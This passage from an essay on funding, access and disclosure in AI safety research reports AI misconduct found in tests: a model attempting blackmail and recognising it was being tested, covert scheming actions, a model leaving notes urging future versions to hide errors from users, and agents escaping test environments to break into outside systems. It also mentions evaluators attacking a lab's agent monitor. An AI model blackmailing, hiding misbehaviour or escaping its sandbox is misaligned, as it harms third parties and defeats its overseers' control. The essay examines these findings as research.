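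The agents also depended on other people's research. On sycophancy, one run with an initial review of published work scored 29.4 percent and one run without it scored 20.7 percent, although two runs are weak evidence. The method also needs a fault that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research whose success is hard to judge. If so, automation will make it much cheaper to fix known faults than to discover new ones, and the exploratory work that companies have least reason to fund will remain expensive.

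### Anthropic's conduct in 2026

Anthropic is a useful test of the view because safety is central to its public identity and it has more to lose than most companies from neglecting it. If commercial incentives are not enough to make Anthropic pay for safety research, they are unlikely to be enough for its competitors.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would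 lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now distinguishes between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. The same distinction appears in the five-lab example, between labs that decide separately and labs that share a budget.

The record before February gives the view some support. Anthropic reports that it introduced safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost to the company, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. Those safeguards mainly protect people who will never buy anything from Anthropic, so a company will evidently pay to give outsiders some protection. It becomes less willing when protection gets harder, and competition is only part of the reason. Anthropic also cites slow government action, doubt about whether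 its models had crossed the policy's thresholds, and a RAND report that the highest standard of security would probably require help from national security agencies.

The revision is better evidence of what Anthropic expects than of any cut in research, since the company says it has not yet had to choose whether to pause alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that earlier versions already let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the promise had always depended on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

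Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress on them. It says that these goals can conflict with commercial priorities and that publishing them helps get the work done. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one goal on 6 October, almost three months early. That goal was to develop an automated method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

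Anthropic also moved staff, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The account came out on 31 August, a month after the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The move does not appear to have been a response to those incidents, since it began in early April and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

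The timing supports this view, since Anthropic gave up product work before any public accident forced it to. But the purpose fits the worry about composition, because Anthropic was mostly protecting itself. Its models had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. By Anthropic's account, the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The July incidents happened during such evaluations, after someone misconfigured an outside test environment and left it connected to the internet. The intrusions hit other people's systems rather than the ones Anthropic had strengthened. This oversight could have had other causes, but a company that follows its own interests would tend to make it.

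The accidents led Anthropic to pause external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier tasks on which such models learn by trial and error.

In Anthropic's latest step, chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pre-training its next model, the first stage of building it, from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes the decision as a pause in releases. More than 100 further employees would move to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

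HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that shares in the newly listed company were up 8 percent, so investors did not seem to mind its caution. But one day's share price is weak evidence that caution is profitable, because investors may have been reacting to something else.

In the same essay, Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing and control the pace of development. A company that thought its commercial incentives were enough would see little need for such laws, although an established firm can also gain from rules that burden its rivals. Anthropic's critics have more specific doubts. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange between Amodei and one critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei lists choices that cost the company money, such as delaying a model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing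 to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft bill that would override much of state law.

Calvin also lists a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Supporters of this view argue that good safety research requires the most capable models. If so, almost anything a lab spends to stay ahead can count as spending on safety. The argument is hard for outsiders to refute, and it suits a company that wants to grow.

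Most of the evidence about Anthropic's efforts comes from Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, objects to this in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. Anthropic had withheld a model from the public and presented this as a public service. Khlaaf said the decision served the company's "safety first" image, and that withholding the model even from independent evaluators "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

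## The view that the shortage is access, because the knowledge can be kept private

Khlaaf complained that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims, not that the company spends too little on safety. People who hold the access view think this is the usual state of AI safety research. Any number of people could use what a lab learns about its own model, but the lab can keep it secret. It can also keep outsiders from studying the model and discovering the same thing themselves. Paying outsiders more does not fix either problem.

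METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had no obvious shortage of money in 2026. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and eventually six. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More money could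 have paid for more investigators, but OpenAI decided how long they could spend on site.

### How a finding stays private

The simplest way to keep knowledge private is not to publish it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a section on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the report relies substantially on evidence the public cannot see, including Anthropic's test suites, its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and an internal survey on how staff use its models. Readers of the report get summaries of this evidence, though METR saw some of it through other work with the company.

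Publication does not always help, because some of what researchers know is tacit, meaning they can do it but cannot fully write it down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none had succeeded from written sources alone, and that those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser.

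AI testing has come to depend more on knowledge that developers can keep private. Many early tests treated models as chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and anyone can ask a chatbot questions. An agent needs a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and a tester who sets it up badly may conclude that the model is weaker than it is. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the model with a setup guide written for outside assessors. Without the guide, a tester would have had to work out OpenAI's techniques by trial and error.

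Readers also need expertise. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), argued that a firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge depends on what it already knows, much of which comes from its own research. This weakens the free-riding argument a little, because a lab that has to do research to understand its rivals' work has less reason to leave the research to them. But it also means that free access does less for organisations without a research team. A regulator with no interpretability researchers, for example, gets little from a published interpretability method.

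Michel Callon took this further in *Is Science a Public Good?* (1994), arguing that science is not public by nature. A statement in a journal is useless without instruments, trained staff and much other knowledge, all of which cost money and can have owners. How public a result is depends on how widely those things have spread. On this account, even Microsoft's backdoor scanner is public only for people who can run it.

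Callon still wanted public support for science, but for different reasons from Arrow's. He thought markets tend to settle on a few established ways of doing things, and that public science is valuable because it keeps other possibilities open. He was not writing about AI, but his argument would favour funding groups that study models differently from the way the labs do, even if the labs already spend plenty.

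Producing a finding also takes chips and people, which are rivalrous even when the result is not. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. An evaluator cannot be at two labs on the same day, and an engineer explaining a training run to outsiders is not working on the next one. Giving outsiders access therefore takes computing power and staff time from a lab's other work, even when the lab has no information to protect.

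### When a finding becomes a club good

James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) explains the economics of sharing within a group. Members of a swimming club split the cost of the pool, so each new member lowers the others' share but makes the pool more crowded. The club should stop admitting people once the extra crowding outweighs the saving. Extra members don't crowd a research finding, but each one makes a leak more likely.

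Suppose that a collection of jailbreaks costs $9 million to put together, and that every other member with whom a lab shares it adds $1 million to that lab's expected losses from leaks. If n members split the cost equally, each bears, in millions of dollars,

9/n + (n − 1).

This comes to $9 million for a lab on its own, $5.5 million each for two labs, $5 million each for three and $5.25 million each for four, so the club has three members. Suppose a university that cannot pay asks to join. Another copy of the collection costs nothing, but the labs turn the university away because admitting it would add $1 million to each lab's expected losses. If the university could have used the collection to do $10 million worth of good for the public, society is $7 million worse off, since the three labs avoided only $3 million in expected losses.

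The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's arrangement with METR is similar. Six METR employees now work inside the company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. The club is therefore smaller than METR. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from the six by default, because evaluators may work for other companies too and it fears leaks.

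Companies have reason to share some safety findings. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that certain safety advances give a company little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. One example is a carefully defined risk threshold, the level of danger at which a developer must act. Giving outside testers access can also help a company's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it worked with a range of outside testers.

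Giving evaluators access is harder when the same information reveals both a danger and a trade secret. Records of how a company rewarded its model during training, for example, might explain why the model deceives people but also show a rival how to build it. A person who knows the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

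### What each level of access can show

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts and read the answers may reach the wrong conclusions about a model. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's internals and to the documents, code and data behind it. Access comes in roughly five levels, and at each level auditors can answer a question that they couldn't answer at the previous one.

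Prompting shows whether a model will do a specific harmful thing in a specific situation. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional user in a test. Scale AI's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* describes a similar test, run before Anthropic had released its method, that produced notably different results. Scale used a dozen invented emails that revealed an affair and a plan to replace the model. Opus repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test, so Scale rewrote the emails until Opus stopped doing so. The reasoning of two other models was hidden, so Scale could not report whether they had recognised the test. Prompting is a poor way to study rare behaviour, because a model that refuses a thousand times in a row may still comply once in a million.

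Output probabilities help researchers study rare behaviour. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and some APIs reveal these numbers. Suppose a harmful answer is 20 words long and the model gives each word a probability of one half, given the words before it. The chance of that exact answer is one half to the 20th power, or about one in a million. A researcher can calculate this from a single pass through the text, but would need millions of prompts to see the answer appear. The calculation covers only one wording, and there may be many others. Researchers also cannot tell from the probabilities whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse.

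Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, is a way to tell those apart. If a small amount of extra training brings the ability back, the model already had it. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its view at the time that it could not judge the risks reliably without access to the final version of the model and doing its own fine-tuning. A lab can provide a partial substitute, as when METR received a second, "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without the usual refusals.

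Retraining can also show whether a remedy works, though not always why. With Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, OpenAI trained versions of two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other. But the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

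To investigate that, a researcher needs the model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can then look for an internal signal that the model treats the situation as a test, suppress the signal and see whether the good behaviour goes away. Researchers can learn much less from a model's internals about where a behaviour came from. If a model calmly accepts being shut down in a test, it may have learned a general lesson, or its developer may have trained it on that same test.

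TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an argument by John Steidley of Palisade Research that only training records can settle this question. Usage data, the records of what a model does in ordinary work, can show whether it misbehaves outside tests, but neither kind of record can show how it will behave in a situation that has not yet come up. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher, who says it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the tests. Access does not solve that problem, which the labs also face.

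Casper and colleagues' argument still holds, but the options have changed since 2024. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can be given more than the answers without being given the activations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including this reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but it is useful only if it reflects how the model reaches its decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that its scheming results depend on this.

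Casper and colleagues also expected companies to worry about leaks. They suggested that auditors work on the company's premises or through special interfaces, so that no copy of the model leaves the company. In 2026 some evaluators began working on company premises.

### Who has access in late 2026

Most researchers can still only prompt the leading proprietary models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free credits for their APIs. The credits lower research costs, but by themselves they do not give access to the models' internals or training data.

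Even prompting can be risky for the researcher. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported that more than 200 people signed an open letter in March 2024 asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise to leave good-faith testers alone. According to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often ruled out the research needed to find a model's weaknesses. Companies enforced these terms unevenly, but they could close a researcher's account or even sue, and researchers often had no formal way to appeal. The threat of losing an account may be enough to deter someone whose other work depends on it.

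The paper behind the letter, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), asked for two protections. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing good-faith testers, and a technical one would stop them from closing the testers' accounts. A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), proposed standard flaw reports, company programmes to accept them, and a way to pass them on to other developers, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

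These proposals would cost companies little and would cover both graduate students and well-connected nonprofits, but they would not give anyone deeper access. The agreements that companies made with outside evaluators in 2026 do give deeper access, but only to organisations that the companies pick.

Government institutes get access earlier than most outsiders. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later looked for security flaws in the released version. CAISI found two that at first seemed useless to attackers. It combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let someone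 take over the computers the agent was using.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result because the flaw was in its own product. Testers can also look for problems that a company may be less eager to hear about. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how the UK institute and Apollo received early versions of a model and tested for behaviour such as self-preservation and strategic deception. They could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had stricter terms, which required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the published post.

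In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and promised that independent evaluators would work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The negotiations were difficult. As late as 5 October, according to Reuters's sources, both companies wanted strict control over what the evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Both companies partly disputed this. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time.

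Anthropic has now partly carried out its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that the six METR employees had offices, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

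OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. Most of the terms are given as thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
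| Apollo at OpenAI | Training data, test results and partly trained models, to check four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | One training run; the two sides have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment |
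| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

This access goes well beyond prompting, since Apollo can query a model at several points in its training and see which behaviour earned rewards. It may therefore be able to tell when a fault appeared. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo gave no start date.

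This is still less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Conversations matter because staff can tell an evaluator what she has forgotten to ask. Apollo can publish what it learns that way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

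OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this type of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman had promised more. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, says he asked his colleagues why outside auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access after the promise. He may have his own reasons to criticise the company, but the published terms support his complaint.

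thezvi makes what may be the most important objection, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. CAISI's work gave OpenAI a chance to fix a security flaw. A finding that OpenAI had broken its own rules would mostly give it trouble. If companies open up only where they expect to gain, outsiders will get the least access to the questions on which independent evidence is most valuable. Anthropic's terms with METR are a partial exception, since METR may publish its view of the company's practices.

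Some evaluators depend on the companies in other ways. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Public or philanthropic money would help here even on the access view, because an evaluator with its own funding has less to lose by displeasing a lab.

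Public computing power helps university groups that lack chips, but it doesn't let them examine the inside of a proprietary model. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers time on government supercomputers, along with computing and other services donated by companies.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

The main reply to the access view is that researchers can instead use open-weight models, which they can fine-tune and inspect. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If so, anyone with enough chips will soon be able to study most questions about what today's proprietary models can do.

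Open models have already proved useful, for instance in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases open-weight models, now helps to pay for such work. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The company suggests studying when training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave much more widely, and whether this could happen by accident. It also suggests studying whether filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data reduces the harm the model can do, or whether someone could restore the ability with further training.

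For some questions, an open model is the best thing to study. Anyone can download one and try to remove its safeguards, so Thinking Machines wants researchers to estimate how much time, data and effort this would take. Researchers cannot use a closed model to learn how well safeguards hold up against someone who has the weights. For general questions about how training goes wrong, an open model is probably good enough, at least until there is evidence that the answer changes with scale.

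The four-month lag probably understates how far open models are behind the models that labs are running. An estimate like Epoch's can cover only models that outsiders have been able to score, and labs use new models internally before release. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during the companies' own tests, and a similar accident may already have happened by the time an open model catches up.

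Models with similar scores can also have different faults. OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Outsiders can use an open model to study whether training tends to produce such notes, but they would need Sol's own records to learn how often it wrote them and whether later versions followed the advice.

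Other questions concern the company more than the model. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. An open-weight release would not have let them do this, because the monitoring system is not part of the model. Nor would open weights let outsiders check whether a company followed its safety policy, or trained a model on the test that it later passed.

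Companies also release open weights voluntarily. A developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, but it can keep its next model closed, and researchers would then fall further behind every month. A rule requiring labs to release small "analogs" of their frontier models would give researchers a more dependable supply, and the analogs might share faults with the originals that unrelated open models lack. Researchers would still not have the training records, the monitoring system or anyone to interview.

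## The view that some safety research should stay closed, because the knowledge can do harm

On the fourth view, findings that help attackers should stay closed no matter who paid for them. Samuelson's condition adds up what a public good is worth to everyone. For most research, an extra reader adds a little to that total or leaves it unchanged, but when a finding helps attackers, an extra reader may reduce the total by whatever that reader's victims lose. In the textbook example of a public good, a lighthouse guides one more ship without becoming less useful to the others, and no ship becomes dangerous by seeing it. In practice some do, and Britain dimmed many of its lighthouses in the Second World War because they guided enemy ships too.

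Someone who holds this view can still think safety research is underfunded, because secrecy stops rivals from free-riding on a lab's discoveries but gives the lab no reason to consider harm to outsiders. There may still be a good case for public funding, though not for publishing all the research it supports.

### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is an obvious example. A general idea can be enough to help a capable reader cause harm, and so can the news that something is possible, since it shows that the effort is worth making. Bostrom adds that experts can make even published facts more dangerous by drawing attention to them, because an attacker has countless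 methods to choose from and public debate about the worst ones narrows the search.

Safety tests can produce information that helps attackers. Suppose a tester tries hundreds of ways to get past a model's safeguards and reports which ones worked. The developer needs the report to fix the model, but an attacker who reads it can skip the attempts that failed. Published defensive methods, such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner, can also help attackers.

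Publishing the questions in a benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to compare models, can make the test unreliable even without an attacker. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so they may train a model on the questions by accident. Bostrom points out that society deliberately keeps people ignorant in many settings, such as juries and drug trials. Exams also depend on test-takers not knowing the questions in advance.

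Keeping the questions secret protects the test but makes its mistakes harder to find. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked a benchmark called R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, and it is right 52.7 percent of the time because that is the share of unsafe records in the set. Its score is

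2 × 1 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.690,

which beats five of the 21 real models that gave enough valid answers. Wang and colleagues could work this out because anyone can get the records and the scoring code. With a secret benchmark, a customer would have had to trust the number.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, saying such models were not dangerous. When he later published his team's model, he accepted that they were dangerous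 and argued that this made openness more important.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that OpenAI and its critics both borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure", and its critics took the arguments that attackers will find a flaw anyway, that defenders need to know about it, and that secrecy is weak protection. These arguments often hold for software, and the paper examines whether they also hold for AI.

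Their framework starts with how much attackers gain from publication. They gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, or if they cannot understand or use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it.

Defenders gain little from knowledge they already had. If it is new to them, the benefit depends on how many people then work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how much it costs to get it to everyone who needs it.

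An invented example shows how these factors interact. Suppose 100 people want to exploit a flaw, and each tries one system at random. If nobody publishes the flaw, 20 of them find it anyway and succeed. If a researcher publishes it, 80 can use it, but defenders fix a share *f* of the systems. Publication then reduces the number of successful attacks if

80(1 − *f*) < 20, which gives *f* > 75 percent.

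Suppose that 80 attackers would each attack one system if a software flaw were published, and that 20 of them would find the flaw anyway. If updates reach 95 percent of systems, publication cuts successful attacks from 20 to 4. If only 30 percent of potential victims can protect themselves, publication raises the number to 56. The result also depends on what attackers and defenders could do without publication. If 60 of the attackers would have found the flaw anyway, publication reduces successful attacks once defenders fix more than 25 percent of systems. If only 20 would have found it, but defenders would have fixed half of the systems without help, silence leads to 10 successful attacks, and publication lowers that number only if more than 87.5 percent of systems get fixed.

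Software has most of the features that favour publication, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. The case for publication is weaker still for nuclear weapons, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against them.

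Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to look more like the locks. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. That attack exploits people's useful habit of recognising one another by voice, which cannot be changed quickly. A program that detects synthetic speech would help only if somebody monitored the calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The researchers who built Grover, a model that generates fake news for study, found that articles that slipped past their detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many of them.

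Shevlane and Dafoe also expected many of the defenders to be large technology companies, which are the most likely to discover a useful insight without reading about it. They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion covers only deliberate misuse, and they did not weigh that harm against the ordinary benefits of open science, which they thought could still outweigh it.

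The comparison with software fits some of today's safety research better than it fitted GPT-2. If a tester finds a jailbreak in a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can change the model or its filters for everyone at once, as a company would repair its website. The fix may be incomplete, since a model that resists one wording can give in to another. If the same jailbreak works on an open-weight model, nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. A finding can therefore be fairly safe to publish about one model and unsafe about another, and deciding whether to publish is difficult because jailbreaks often work on both.

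Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers shouldn't justify publishing a result by saying that a rival group will publish it soon anyway, because if every group reasons that way, everyone publishes. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible as ethics, but a group has little incentive to follow it alone, since a group that holds back loses the credit for the discovery and may not prevent any harm.

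### Safety methods that make models more capable

A safety method can also do harm by making models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly from researchers who were worried about AI risk, and it helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. If more capable models are more dangerous, publishing a method like this adds to the problem as well as helping to solve it.

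In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far safety and capability overlap. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relationship, and −100 percent means the reverse order.

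| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
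| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the safety benchmarks studied were closely tied to capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its truthfulness score rise, and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also expected safetywashing in grant applications, since researchers have a reason to present capability work as safety work when a funder is paying for safety. They advised safety researchers to leave properties that improve with capability to the people already improving capability. This advice is useful for a public funder because companies have plenty of reason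 to pay for that work themselves.

These results, though, are only indirect evidence that safety research causes harm. Ren and colleagues compared finished models and found that capable models do well on many safety tests, but they did not test whether adding a safety method made any model more capable. The correlations may also change. In their post, adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models, and they thought the same might happen with sycophancy. One reader, nostalgebraist, observed that a benchmark on which every model scores about the same is of little use for advertising, however closely it tracks capability.

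Wang and colleagues' later results, from up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, suggest more caution about these numbers. The link with capability depended on how they scored the same benchmark. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had results from just nine models.

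Different safety benchmarks also disagreed with one another. Of 18 models, a small Llama model came top on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, and bottom at recognising safe records on R-Judge. An incompetent agent can look safe on AgentHarm because it fails at the harmful task. (Wang and colleagues ran each test once per model and describe their analysis as exploratory.)

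Safety research that also improves capability doesn't always need to be secret either. If a method makes models both safer and more capable, even careless developers will want to use it without being forced to. adamk and colleagues hope for training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. A lab that kept such a technique to itself would slow its rivals but also leave their customers with less safe models. The case for secrecy is strongest for work that adds a lot to capability and little to safety, but such work hardly counts as safety research.

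### MIRI's decision to stop publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, acted on this worry before most of the field took it seriously. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that the institute would keep most new results to itself unless it had a specific reason to release them. He described the research as an attempt at "deconfusion", or learning to think clearly about problems that nobody yet knew how to state properly.

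Soares thought that such insights might also help people build more capable AI. He added that MIRI's researchers thought more freely without this worry, because they could share an idea with a colleague and not consider its danger until someone wanted to publish it. Explaining the work to outsiders also took time, and he doubted that half-formed ideas would help them much. Only the worry about capability involves an information hazard, while the other reasons would apply to any small group that would rather do research than write papers.

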